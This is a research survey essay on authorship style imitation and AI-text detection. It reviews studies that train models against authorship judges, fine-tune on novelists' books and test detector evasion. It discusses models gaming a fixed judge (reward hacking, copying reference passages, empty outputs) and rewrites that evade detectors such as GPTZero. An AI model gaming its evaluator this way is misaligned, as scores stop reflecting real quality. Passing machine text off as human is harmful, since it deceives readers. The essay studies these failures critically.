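Rivera Soto and colleagues recommend judging a student or an online account on several pieces of writing instead of one. That is sensible, but their test was easier than the situation they have in mind. Their human test texts came one from each author, so a pool of 50 human comments mixed the habits of 50 people, and individual quirks largely cancelled out. Fifty essays by one student all share that student's quirks, so their scores aren't independent. If any two documents by the same writer have a correlation of r, the gap becomes

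d / √(r + (1 − r)/n)

With d = 0.3 and r = 0.1, averaging 50 documents gives an AUROC of 73%, compared with 93% if r were 0, and no number of documents can raise it above 75%. If a student's natural style resembles a machine's, essay after essay would look machine-written, and pooling them would make the detector more confident in its mistake. Comparing new essays with the student's earlier work would avoid much of this error, because the student's quirks appear in both.

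### Rewriting until the difference disappears

In principle, an imitator could respond to pooling by shrinking the gap further. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026), in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, prove that, under certain assumptions, repeated rewriting can bring machine text as close as one likes to human writing. The paper reports no experiments.

In their model, a text has a fixed number of sentences, and each sentence has a finite list of acceptable phrasings. One step picks a sentence at random and proposes another phrasing, which a rule accepts or rejects. Phrasings that a scoring language model considers probable come up more often. After many steps, the chance of ending with a particular text is proportional to

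exp(β × L)

where L is the logarithm of the probability that the scoring model gives the text, and β sets how strongly the process favours probable wording. The main assumption is that human writing follows this same formula for some value of β. The imitator estimates that value from examples of human writing and rewrites accordingly.

Ponde and colleagues measure the remaining difference by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any set of texts. It is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never produce the same text. In the simplest case, where the sentences don't affect each other's scores, the distance from the target after k steps is at most

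n × exp(−a × k / n)

for a text of n sentences, where a is the share of proposals that the rule accepts. For ten sentences and a = 0.5, about 106 steps bring the distance below 0.05. The error from estimating β shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√m for m human examples.

These bounds, combined with the arithmetic of pooling, give a rough estimate of what an imitator would need. To keep the AUROC at 58% when an investigator averages 50 documents, the imitator would need a gap about seven times smaller than for a single document (√50 ≈ 7.1). For the ten-sentence text, that takes only about 39 more rewriting steps, but 50 times as many human examples, because the error falls with the square root of the number of examples. If the bounds are a good guide, the number of examples an imitator needs grows in proportion to the number of documents an investigator can pool.

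The assumption about β makes the problem much easier than it is. A single number can represent how much someone favours predictable wording, but not Hamilton's preference for "upon" or another writer's habit of leaving out capitals. The model also never splits, merges or reorders sentences, so the imitator can't adopt a person's way of dividing their thoughts into sentences.

Ponde and colleagues also prove a version without this assumption, in which the imitator learns how to rewrite directly from human responses to the same prompt. The number of responses this version requires grows with the number of acceptable versions of the text. A text of ten sentences, each with five acceptable phrasings, has 5¹⁰ versions, or nearly ten million. To bring the distance down to about 0.1, the bound requires roughly a billion human responses to that one prompt.

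## Models rewarded for writing like Austen, Dickens, Hardy and Twain

Most of the rewards described so far were for sounding human. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for sounding like a particular novelist. They trained a separate copy of an eight-billion-parameter model to write short stories in the style of each of four novels: Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, Thomas Hardy's *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* and Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. The trained models scored far higher for style than much larger models did. But the program that calculated these scores had also supplied the reward, so it's hard to tell how much the prose improved.

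### A judge that compares two passages

The program, which Liu and colleagues call a judge, does authorship verification by scoring how similar two passages are. They started from GTE-large, an embedding model designed to match texts by meaning. It hardly distinguished authors, giving passages by the same author an average similarity of 0.72 and passages by different authors 0.66.

The researchers retrained the judge on 978 books by 489 authors from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of out-of-copyright books. They compared only books with the same library subject, such as adventure stories or historical fiction, so that the judge couldn't tell authors apart by broad topic alone. The target score was 1 for passages from two different books by the same author and 0 for passages by different authors.

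A judge that only ever answers 0 or 1 would be a poor guide early in training, when every imitation is bad and the model needs to know which is slightly less bad. Liu and colleagues therefore made pairs with targets in between. They removed 10% to 90% of the sentences from a passage and had GPT-oss-20B, an OpenAI model, write replacements. If r₁ and r₂ are the shares of sentences replaced in the two passages,

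target = [(1 − r₁²) × (1 − r₂²)]²

rounded to the nearest tenth. Replacing 30% of each passage gives a target of 0.7, and replacing half of each gives 0.3. For targets above 0.5 they used passages by the same author, and for targets below 0.5 passages by different authors. After training on 100,000 pairs, the average similarities were 0.68 for the same author and 0.27 for different authors.

The intermediate pairs are flawed because those with little machine text are always by one author and those with a lot are always by two. The judge could learn these targets by estimating how much GPT-oss had written, without learning anything about the authors. If so, a high style score partly reflects not sounding like a machine. But GPT-oss-120B, a larger model from the same family, later scored higher than the other untrained models for all four novelists, which would be odd if the judge mainly penalised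 that family's style.

The judge also hadn't been trained on the kind of comparison the reward required. Its training pairs were either two real passages or two partly rewritten ones. When scoring the model's stories during the model's training, the judge had to compare a real passage with a story written entirely by a machine.

### From imitation stories to rewards

The model first learned from examples. GPT-oss-120B wrote about 80,000 stories of roughly 1,500 words from 50 plots, then wrote versions that imitated each target book. Liu and colleagues filtered all of these with the judge and trained the model on what was left.

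They then used GRPO, training a separate copy for each novelist. Each prompt paired a plot with a 1,500-word passage from the target book, and the model wrote 16 stories for it. The reward was

reward = 0.6 × style + 0.3 × content + 0.1 × completeness

The style score was the similarity between the story and the passage, as measured by the judge. The content score was a mark out of nine from another language model, divided by ten. The completeness score depended on the story's length and whether it finished with "THE END".

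The content mark covered grammar, clarity, coherence and concision, as well as whether the story followed the plot. This sometimes conflicted with the style reward. Huckleberry Finn's grammar is nonstandard from the first page, and few readers would call Dickens concise, so a faithful imitation of either could lose marks. One mark was worth 0.03, as much as a 0.05 gain in style similarity, so the conflict was small, but it affected every story.

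The KL penalty was so light that it barely discouraged the model from moving a long way to raise its score from the judge. Liu and colleagues tried five values of β on the Twain model and chose 0.0005, which gave slightly better results than no penalty. At that value, a KL divergence of 10 lowers the reward by 0.005, less than the model gains from 0.01 more similarity.

The table shows average style scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column covers Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3, which have 27 to 70 billion parameters.

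| Target | Trained model | GPT-oss-120B | Three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austen | 0.984 | 0.521 | 0.283–0.422 |
| Twain | 0.962 | 0.663 | 0.473–0.496 |
| Hardy | 0.819 | 0.511 | 0.275–0.337 |
| Dickens | 0.807 | 0.370 | 0.271–0.298 |

Prompts with examples made little difference. GPT-oss-120B gained between 0.03 and 0.07, and the trained models lost about 0.01.

The comparison leaves out the most useful model, the one trained on the imitation stories but not yet rewarded. Without its scores, nobody can tell how much GRPO added. The larger models had no training for this task, so their lower scores may be due to the lack of training on those stories as much as the lack of reward.

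### One judge throughout

The judge selected the example stories, supplied most of the reward, influenced the choice of KL penalty and calculated the final scores. If it overrated a certain kind of opening sentence, the filter would keep more stories with that opening, the reward would make the model write it more often, and the final scores would rise as if the style had improved. Liu and colleagues did not use a held-out classifier or human readers, which might have revealed the error.

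They kept *Pride and Prejudice* and *Tess* out of the judge's training data, and describe this as a check on external validity. This rules out the possibility that the judge had memorised those two books, but a model can still find weaknesses in how a judge handles books it has never seen.

The test stories used ten plots that Liu and colleagues had held out of the GRPO training. But all 50 plots had apparently appeared in the earlier example stories, so the ten weren't new to the model.

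### Closer than most real pairs

To get the scores in the table, Liu and colleagues converted each raw similarity s with

style score = (s − a) / (b − a)

where a is the 25th percentile for passages by different authors and b the 75th percentile for passages by the same author. They counted anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Three-quarters of real same-author pairs therefore score below 1.0, the level that the Austen model nearly reached on average.

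They don't give the exact values of a and b, but their benchmark for 1,500-word passages suggests about 0.23 and 0.82. The median same-author pair had a similarity of 0.68, so its style score would be

(0.683 − 0.226) / (0.816 − 0.226) ≈ 0.77

All four trained models averaged more than that. The comparison is approximate, because elsewhere in the paper the gap between a and b is 0.73 instead of 0.59. But rounding is unlikely to explain the Austen result. Since no story can score above 1, an average of 0.984 means that at most about 7% of the stories scored below 0.77, compared with half of the real pairs.

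The cap at 1 also hides how far the model exceeded the level that counts as perfect on the final scale. A story with a raw similarity of 0.95 would score 1.23 without the cap. The reward used the raw similarity, so it kept increasing past that level.

The model may have over-optimised by exaggerating whatever the judge responds to, as the model in the invented example did with "upon". Two books by the same author usually differ somewhat, so stories that almost never show that difference are suspicious.

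However, the real pairs may be the wrong comparison. Each model imitated one book, and the judge compared the model's stories with passages from that same book. The same-author pairs in the judge's training came from different books, and those in the benchmark probably did too. For example, Twain wrote *The Prince and the Pauper* in the third person and set it in Tudor England, so a good imitation of Huck's voice should be closer to *Huckleberry Finn* than that book is. Austen may also be more consistent than most of the other authors in the benchmark.

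This second explanation probably accounts for some of the high scores, but only up to a point. Two passages from *Pride and Prejudice* share characters and subjects as well as style. A new story with a different plot shares only the style, so it should score lower than another chapter of the novel would. Liu and colleagues could find the upper limit by scoring real passages from the same book against each other. If those averaged 0.85, a story averaging 0.98 would score higher than this explanation allows.

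The model could also raise its score by borrowing from the passage that the judge would use for comparison. The instructions for the early imitation stories forbade reusing distinctive names or more than five words in a row, but the reward did not penalize either. Liu and colleagues warn that the judge may still respond to shared words and meaning, because it began as an embedding of meaning. They also say that using only 50 plots could encourage the model to repeat structures that earn a high reward, such as similar openings.

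### Missing French and dialect

Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores for Dickens and Hardy to the mixture of language in their novels. The model had trouble reproducing the French phrases in *A Tale of Two Cities* and the dialect and archaic words in *Tess*. Readers would notice both omissions. The content mark may have contributed to them by rewarding clean grammar and clarity.

Dialect alone can't be the problem, since *Huckleberry Finn* is in dialect throughout and the Twain model scored 0.962. Keeping up one unusual voice may be easier than switching between a narrator's formal English and farm workers' speech.

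Differences between the books could also explain the gap. If Dickens's style varies a lot between chapters, two real passages from *A Tale of Two Cities* might score only about 0.8 against each other. The Dickens model's 0.807 would then be what a faithful imitation should score. The Hardy model, which has the second-lowest score, might likewise be better than it looks. Without scores between real passages from each book, the ranking is weak evidence of which model imitates its author best.

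### Style or topic?

The warning about shared words and meaning raises the more general question of whether a classifier trained to recognise authors learns their style or their subjects. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tested this with Reddit comments. They trained embeddings to tell which of two comments was by the same person as a third. In one version, the wrong answer was a random comment, usually about something else. In another, it came from the same conversation.

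The embedding trained with random comments had an AUROC of 77% at telling whether two comments were by the same person when the comments by other people were random. This fell to 58% when the other people's comments came from the same conversation, a loss of about 70% of its advantage over guessing. The embedding trained within conversations scored 71% and 69% on the same two tests. It did worse on the random comments because it couldn't use topic as much.

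Wegmann and colleagues also tested whether the embeddings captured style more than content. For example, they measured whether an informal sentence was closer to another informal sentence with a different meaning or to its own formal paraphrase. With the original network, the sentence in the same style was closer 5% of the time. Training with random comments raised this to 24%, and training within conversations raised it to 42%. Even with the best version, the paraphrase was closer more often than not, though the task is hard because the paraphrases share so many words with the originals.

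The judge's training used library subjects to control for topic, much like an intermediate version in this study, in which the wrong answer came from the same forum but a different conversation. That version chose the match in style 32% of the time. Coarse control of topic evidently helps, but a judge could still recognise an author's favourite settings within a label like "adventure stories".

Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They hid all the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the training texts, nearly half of all words, and the resulting embeddings were only slightly worse at finding other texts by the same author. They also used an automatic paraphraser to change the wording of the test texts while keeping the meaning. On Reddit, paraphrasing reduced the average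 of 1/rank from 0.263 to 0.026, where rank is the position of the right author's text in the results. The embedding had therefore depended heavily on phrasing.

The results were weaker for fiction. On fan fiction, paraphrasing lowered the measure from 0.325 to 0.139, a loss of 57% compared with 90% on Reddit. The embedding trained on fan fiction also did worst on other kinds of text. Names seem to be part of the reason. They make up about 35% of the nouns in fan fiction and about 20% elsewhere, and hiding only the names during training improved the embedding on all three kinds of text tested. The judge for Austen, Dickens, Hardy and Twain was trained entirely on fiction by fewer than 500 authors, and Liu and colleagues don't report hiding any names.

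Ordinary accuracy can't reveal this problem. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, trained classifiers to tell two English translations of the Bible apart, and varied how many of the same passages appeared in both. They measured the overlap by

α = 1 − I / H

where H is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from, and I is how much of it disappears once the passage is known. With no passages in common, α is 0 and a classifier can succeed by memorising content. With all of them in common, α is 1 and only the wording helps.

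| Training texts | Tested with no shared passages | Tested with all passages shared |
|---|---|---|
| No shared passages | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| All passages shared | 87.4% | 86.7% |

The classifier with the highest accuracy was barely better than guessing when it had to rely on style. A standard test, which keeps the same link between content and label, would have favoured it.

Other recent work leaves open how serious the problem is. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) argues that a single network usually mixes style with content, and uses a separate network for each. By contrast, *Consistent yet Contextual* reports that SADIRI, an authorship embedding, has a profile almost identical to that of an embedding trained to ignore content. This suggests that SADIRI mainly captures style, though similar profiles are only indirect evidence.

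### Earlier rewards for sounding like someone

Two earlier projects suggest how much of a gain might remain when a different judge scores the text. In *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization*, Liu, Agarwal and May (2024) trained a model to rewrite Reddit posts in another user's style. They rewarded similarity to the target author and distance from the original one, both measured with LUAR, a widely used authorship embedding. With these rewards alone, the model sometimes learned to write nothing or almost nothing, so they added a penalty for changing the length.

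Liu, Agarwal and May also used LUAR to measure the results, but the gains were modest. The rewritten posts moved 13.7% of the way to the target style before the reward training and 16.5% after the best version of it. A competing program, which only prompted a language model, did better on some style measures. They explain that it sometimes copied irrelevant content from the target's examples. This copying apparently raised its LUAR scores, which makes the lack of a copying penalty in the novelists' experiment more worrying. In the STEB benchmark, Rivera Soto and colleagues found that one version of LUAR scored 87 on pairs where topic could help and 61 on pairs where it couldn't.

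In a second task, Liu, Agarwal and May rewrote English essays by speakers of one language to resemble those by speakers of another, such as Arabic or Chinese. All the writers had covered the same topics, so topic couldn't help identify a writer's language. A classifier supplied the reward and the score. The share of essays that it assigned to the target language and not the original one rose from 30% to 66%.

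They also gave people three examples of each style and asked which style a rewritten text matched. People chose the target 51.6% of the time for the model without the reward and 53.7% with it (guessing would give 50%). The difference wasn't statistically significant. With about 110 texts from each model, the test could have missed a gain of ten points, but it should have detected one of 36 points if people could recognise these styles. People may not be able to, since they have found similar tasks very hard. In one printed example, though, the trained model did pick up the target writer's "alot", lower-case sentences and spaces before commas. The raters agreed that the reward had damaged the meaning, and their score for it fell from 1.27 to 1.02 on a scale from 0 to 2.

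*Learning to Generate Text in Arbitrary Writing Styles* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to steer a model with an embedding without retraining the model. A program repeatedly hides two tokens of a draft, has a small model fill the gap, and keeps or rejects the change based partly on similarity to the target author. The results were evaluated with two other embeddings. One had the same design as the steering embedding but was trained on more data, and the other was Wegmann and colleagues' topic-controlled embedding.

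| | Related embedding | Topic-controlled embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Real text by the same author | 0.852 | 0.864 |
| Khan and colleagues' program | 0.849 | 0.762 |
| GPT-4 with examples | 0.767 | 0.637 |

The program closed 96% of the gap between GPT-4 and the real author as measured by the related embedding, and 55% as measured by the topic-controlled one.

When the task was to rewrite existing text, which system scored higher depended on the embedding. The program beat GPT-4 by 0.768 to 0.738 on the related embedding and lost by 0.618 to 0.723 on the other. It lost partly because it made about a quarter as many edits as GPT-4, and it preserved the meaning much better. Still, more than half of the program's gain in the first task carried over to the other embedding, so it hadn't merely exploited its own.

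*AuthorMix* (2026) applies a similar check to a system trained with GRPO. The system's outputs still ranked above those of competing systems when held-out scoring functions replaced the ones in the reward. This shows that the training improved more than one score, although a system can outrank its competitors and still write very differently from the author.

### An experiment that would settle it

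Liu and colleagues could find out what their models learned by adding one control training run for each author. The control would start from the same example-trained model and use the same prompts and passages, but its reward would include only content and completeness. All the models would then write stories from the same new plots so that, as with the parallel Bible translations, a classifier couldn't separate the four novelists' models by plot.

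The researchers would replace all names and remove any story that copies phrases from its reference passage. They would then compare the remaining stories with real writing using measures that were not used in the training, such as a count of function words and the topic-controlled embedding. The methods in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* would also be suitable, since prompted imitations did not evade them. None of the scores should be capped.

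Each measure also needs a score for the real author writing something else. This is easy to get for Twain, because Huck also narrates *Tom Sawyer Abroad* in nearly the same voice. If the Twain model's stories were about as close to *Huckleberry Finn* as that book is, and clearly closer than the control's, the model would have learned a good deal of Twain's style. If they were no closer than the control's but the original judge still scored them near 1, the model would have learned mainly to score well with that judge. A result in between, like the 55% that Khan and colleagues found, would give a rough estimate of how much of the improvement was real.

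## Models fine-tuned on an author's books and judged by readers

A model can also learn an author's style directly from the author's books, without a classifier. In this kind of fine-tuning, the model goes through real passages word by word, and training raises the probability it gives to each word the author chose. The quantity to minimise is

loss = −average of log p

where p is the model's probability for the next word in the passage. There is no style score to inflate. A model that expected "upon" too often would be wrong wherever the author wrote something else, and its loss would rise. But it could also lower the loss by memorising the passages.

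In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned models on the works of 30 living authors and had readers compare the models' imitations with those by trained writers. Readers usually found the models' imitations closer to the author's style.

### Trained writers against trained models

Five doctoral students in English helped the researchers choose 50 acclaimed authors, including Virginia Woolf, Ernest Hemingway, Han Kang and Junot Díaz. The human imitators were 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Three of them imitated each author. For each task, they received 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of one real passage, then wrote up to 450 words with the same content as the passage. They were paid $75 per task and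 had no time limit.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. For the 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained that author's copy to reconstruct the passage from the summary. They left the test passage out of the training data.

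The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. In each comparison, they saw one human and one machine imitation, both unlabeled. For writing quality, the judges picked the better-written text. For stylistic fidelity, they also saw the author's real passage and picked the imitation closer to it in style and voice.

| Machine text | Readers | Fidelity: odds ratio | Chose the machine | Quality: odds ratio | Chose the machine |
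|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Trained writers | 0.16 | 29% | 0.13 | 27% |
| Prompted | General readers | 1.06 | 51% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Trained writers | 8.16 | 74% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 16.65 | 80% | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios make the preferences look larger than they are, because they divide the odds of choosing the machine text by the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the share of choices that went to the machine,

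odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means ordinary odds of about 2.9 to 1, or three choices in four. (The percentages for prompted text in the table come from this formula, and those for fine-tuned text are the study's own estimates.)

The study has only one fine-tuned text per author, so its thousands of judgements of fine-tuned writing cover just 30 short passages. A lucky passage could decide the result for one author, but luck can't explain why the fine-tuned model won more than half of the fidelity choices for 29 of the 30.

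Fine-tuning also made the text less likely to be flagged by AI detectors. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted texts but only one of the 30 fine-tuned texts (3%). GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted texts and none of the fine-tuned ones. These results are weak evidence of likeness to an author, since further training on ordinary human prose can remove much of what detectors respond to in post-trained models.

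### What the readers' verdict adds

The readers played no part in the training, and they had the author's own prose in front of them. There is no comparable evidence for any model trained on a classifier's score. Liu and colleagues scored their Austen, Dickens, Hardy and Twain models only with the judge that had supplied the reward. People who judged the essays rewritten by a model trained on a classifier's score found no significant gain in style.

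Readers also answered the questions about style and quality differently, which suggests that they weren't simply choosing the passage they enjoyed more. On the same 90 pairs, the trained writers chose the fine-tuned text 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality. For some pairs, a writer must have chosen the fine-tuned text as the closer imitation even though that writer or another thought the human text was better written.

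Readers compared the models with other imitators, though, not with the author. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) explain in a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, that they left out the author's own passage because readers might recognise it or find it online. The result therefore shows that the models beat trained writers at a short imitation, but not how close either came to the author. Comparing the model's text with an obscure passage by the same author would give a better idea of how close it comes.

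Another useful control would be a model fine-tuned on the wrong author. If a model trained on Murakami also beat the human imitations of Adichie, the gain would have come from dropping the assistant's habits, not from learning Adichie's. I doubt that dropping those habits would explain the whole gain, because the human writers never had them. Losing them should remove a handicap, but it probably wouldn't put the model well ahead of the human writers.

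The researchers also had GPT-4o correct grammar, typing errors and awkward constructions in the fine-tuned texts, and they generated a new version if one left out part of the summary. They apparently left the human texts as written. One printed human imitation of Colson Whitehead has "It's face, a lie", and one of Tony Tulathimutte misspells "fantasizing". This unequal treatment gave the models an advantage on quality, and perhaps a smaller one on style.

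The short texts also limit the result. A 450-word passage can show a narrator's voice, but not whether the model can keep it up for a chapter. A single passage per author also can't reveal a phrase or sentence pattern that the model repeats in everything it writes.

### Style or memory?

Fine-tuning worked about equally well for authors with small and large bodies of work. Tulathimutte's model was trained on two books and Murakami's on 22, and across the 30 authors the amount of training text had almost no relation to readers' preferences. Two books may be enough, or GPT-4o may have already learned about these authors in pretraining, in which case fine-tuning mainly let it use what it had learned.

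Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that fine-tuning can release a surprising amount of memorised text. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand summaries into passages, with a prompt almost identical to the one in the reader study. They then gave the models summaries of books that they had left out of the fine-tuning, and measured

coverage = words of the book that some output reproduced ÷ all words in the book

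A word counted only if it belonged to a matching run of at least five words that didn't come from the prompt. The models had 100 attempts at every passage.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o's outputs matched 7% of a book's text on average, with no matching run longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning on the same author's other books, the average across the three models was 35%. Their outputs matched about 11% of the text of unrelated books by chance, so most of the 35% was recall. Fine-tuning on Murakami alone made the models reproduce text from books by many other authors, including one unbroken passage of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels had a similar effect, but machine-written stories had very little. This suggests that the books were already stored in the models and that training on real literature made them easier to retrieve.

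Leaving a passage out of the fine-tuning data therefore doesn't make it new to the model. In the reader study, the task for Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie was to write a scene from *Americanah* in which Ifemelu speaks at a dinner party about race and love. In the memorisation study, a GPT-4o fine-tuned on Adichie's other books reproduced about 200 words of what appears to be the same speech.

Chakrabarty and colleagues guarded against this by discarding outputs that repeated phrases from the target passage and generating new ones. The rest scored between 0.16 and 0.23 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025), models without any fine-tuning wrote from summaries of emails, posts and articles, and their outputs scored 0.19 to 0.26 against the originals. The two studies used different kinds of text, but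 the fine-tuned models' outputs evidently didn't share an unusual amount of wording with the passages they imitated.

Some outputs reused phrases from elsewhere in the author's books. Matching phrases made up 10% of the words in the Kazuo Ishiguro imitation and 9% in the Whitehead one, although a few of these words came from the prompt. The imitations of five authors had no matching phrases. The models won on style for 29 of the 30 authors, including at least four of these five, so they didn't need to copy whole phrases to win.

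Memorization could still have helped the models in ways that a count of matching words would miss. A model that has partly memorized a scene might put its details in the same order or use a similar image in different words, and a reader comparing it with the original would probably judge the two similar. Testing the models on an author's newest book, published after GPT-4o was trained, would avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues also warn that people who fine-tune a model on an author's style may unknowingly publish some of the author's sentences.

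### Five samples from an ordinary writer

Most people who want a model to write like them will paste in a few samples instead of training it. Wang and colleagues tested this approach on news articles, work emails, forum posts and blogs by 400 ordinary writers. They gave each of six models five samples of one person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, then asked it to expand the summary in the person's style.

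The researchers evaluated the models' text in four ways. An attribution classifier picked the five most likely authors from a list of 50 to 150, and a verification classifier predicted whether the model's text and the real text had the same author. A third measure compared the frequencies of many linguistic features with the writer's usual frequencies. GPTZero classified the text as human or AI-written. The table shows results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators.

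| | News | Emails | Forum posts | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right author in the top five: real text | 94.9% | 79.8% | 89.7% | 95.5% |
| With five samples | 92.2% | 59.6% | 35.6% | 44.3% |
| With no samples | 87.7% | 28.9% | 19.1% | 19.6% |
| Verified as the same author, five samples | 97.4% | 96.4% | 65.9% | 21.3% |
| GPTZero's verdict was "human", five samples | 20.5% | 54.3% | 20.8% | 18.7% |

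The high scores on news are weak evidence that the model imitated style. In the third row, the model saw no samples, so it can't have been imitating anyone's style. The classifier still linked its articles to the right journalist 88% of the time, because journalists tend to stick to particular subjects and the summary revealed the subject. The verification classifier had the same weakness, accepting 94% of the news articles and 86% of the emails written without samples.

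On the attribution test, the samples closed about 62% of the gap for news, 60% for emails, 23% for forum posts and 33% for blogs, where the gap is between text written without samples and the person's real writing. The news figure is unreliable because the gap there is only seven points. Still, the ranking supports the researchers' conclusion that the models imitated formal writing better than casual writing. The email result may be partly due to greetings and sign-offs, which are easy to copy from a sample.

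Giving the models up to ten samples instead of two made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the target made the results worse, lowering top-five attribution for emails from 69% to 36% on average for three of the models. For forum posts, choosing samples of about the same length as the target raised the share that GPTZero accepted as human from 11% to 52%, but lowered the share closest to the right writer's feature profile from 72% to 57%.

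Wang and colleagues didn't use human readers, and their models are now old. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 closed most of a similar gap with one sample. The reader study is also dated, because its prompted texts came from 2024 models. A current model given the same 20 excerpts might do considerably better against the trained writers, so the difference between prompting and fine-tuning could be smaller today.

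### Copying the sample

Putting a writer's text in the prompt also gives the model something to copy. Ameen and colleagues gave Gemini an excerpt from a named author and had it rewrite machine-written answers. The median score on the QuillBot detector fell from 100% to 0%, and two-thirds of the rewrites scored 0%.

The rewrites scored lower the more five-word sequences they took from the excerpt:

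| Sequences copied from the excerpt | Rewrites | Average detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 663 | 15.2% |
| 5% to 20% | 213 | 3.9% |
| Over 20% | 115 | 1.5% |

Copied human sentences would make a machine text look more human, so some of these low scores probably reflect the author's own prose rather than Gemini's imitation of it. But copying can't explain most of the fall. Leaving out every rewrite that copied 5% or more raises the rewrites' average only from 11.2% to 15.2%, compared with 67.9% for the originals. Every rewrite in the style of the journalist George Monbiot scored 0%, and these typically copied nothing.

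The cause of the fall is less clear. The study has no baseline in which Gemini simply rewrote the answers to sound human, or followed an anonymous sample, so the named authors may have contributed little. It used one detector and scored each text once. More than a quarter of the original answers had scored below 20%, so the detector was already missing many machine texts.

Nobody checked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, and there's reason to doubt that they did, because the much longer ones often turned practical advice into a personal essay. In some prompts, the researchers had to tell Gemini to stop opening with "I was talking to a friend". The same stock opening in imitations of several authors suggests that the model had a default style for personal essays.

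### How far to trust readers

Readers may prefer writing that is less like the author's. Chakrabarty and Dhillon collected written reasons from the trained writers and from 131 general readers. The general readers mostly praised text that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for very long sentences. The complaint was fair because that reader was judging quality, but anyone who applied the same taste when judging style would mark down the better imitation.

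The trained writers paid more attention to the narrator's voice, imagery and sentence structure, but one of them, after learning which texts were machine-written, said that they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. The writers' judgements of style and quality had a correlation of 0.64 for prompted texts and 0.39 for fine-tuned ones, perhaps because obvious machine habits no longer hurt both style and quality. Among general readers, the correlation fell only from 0.52 to 0.45.

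General readers also often disagreed with each other. On the style of prompted texts, their agreement score (Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement) was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for the trained writers. Given how the choices were split, two general readers agreed about 55% of the time and two trained writers about 83%. Random disagreement pulls results towards 50%, so it can't have produced the 80% preference for fine-tuned text. Shared taste could have contributed to that preference, and so could the content, since a reader with the original alongside might favour whichever version included more of its details.

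Readers also tend not to notice when a model uses a feature too often or too rarely, so a model that overdid a famous mannerism, such as Díaz's mixture of Spanish and English slang, might win more comparisons than a faithful one. The fine-tuning loss discourages this because it penalises both overuse and underuse. If readers' choices became the reward, this protection would disappear, and the model could learn to write whatever readers pick, as other models have learned to write whatever scores well with classifiers.

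Comparing function word counts in the 30 passages from the fine-tuned models with those in the authors' books would detect some of what readers miss. Each passage is under 450 words, which is too short to test individually, but the models could easily write fifty more for each author.

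## A classifier retrained alongside the model: bug fixes and stories

Researchers can discourage a model from overusing a habit by training it against a discriminator that they keep retraining on the model's latest output. Fine-tuning on an author's books has a similar effect. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combined a discriminator with a correctness check to train models to repair programs, solve number puzzles and write stories.

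### What an ideal discriminator rewards

Suppose that a certain kind of text makes up a share h of human writing and a share m of the model's output, and that the discriminator sees equal amounts of both. It gives this kind of text a score D, its estimate of the chance that a person wrote it. Training the discriminator maximises

h log D + m log(1 − D)

The slope of this expression is h/D − m/(1 − D), which is zero when

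D* = h / (h + m)

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced this kind of training, contains the same result. It also proves that a model trained against the ideal discriminator does best only when its output has exactly the same distribution as the real examples. The discriminator then scores everything 0.5 because it has no way to distinguish the model's output from the real examples.

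For example, suppose people use three styles in shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while a model uses them in shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. An ideal classifier trained to tell the two apart would give the styles scores of 0.71, 0.5 and 0.29. The table shows the model's average reward if the researcher freezes this classifier, and if the classifier instead keeps adapting to whatever the model writes.

| What the model writes | Fixed classifier | Ideal discriminator |
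|---|---|---|
| Its original mixture | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| The human mixture | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Only the first style | 0.71 | 0.33 |

The fixed classifier gives its highest reward to a model that has dropped two of the three styles. The ideal discriminator gives that model a reward of only 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.33, because the first style is twice as common in the model's output as in human writing.

With D* as the reward, the average over all kinds of text is

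Σ hm / (h + m) = 1/2 − 1/4 × Σ (h − m)² / (h + m)

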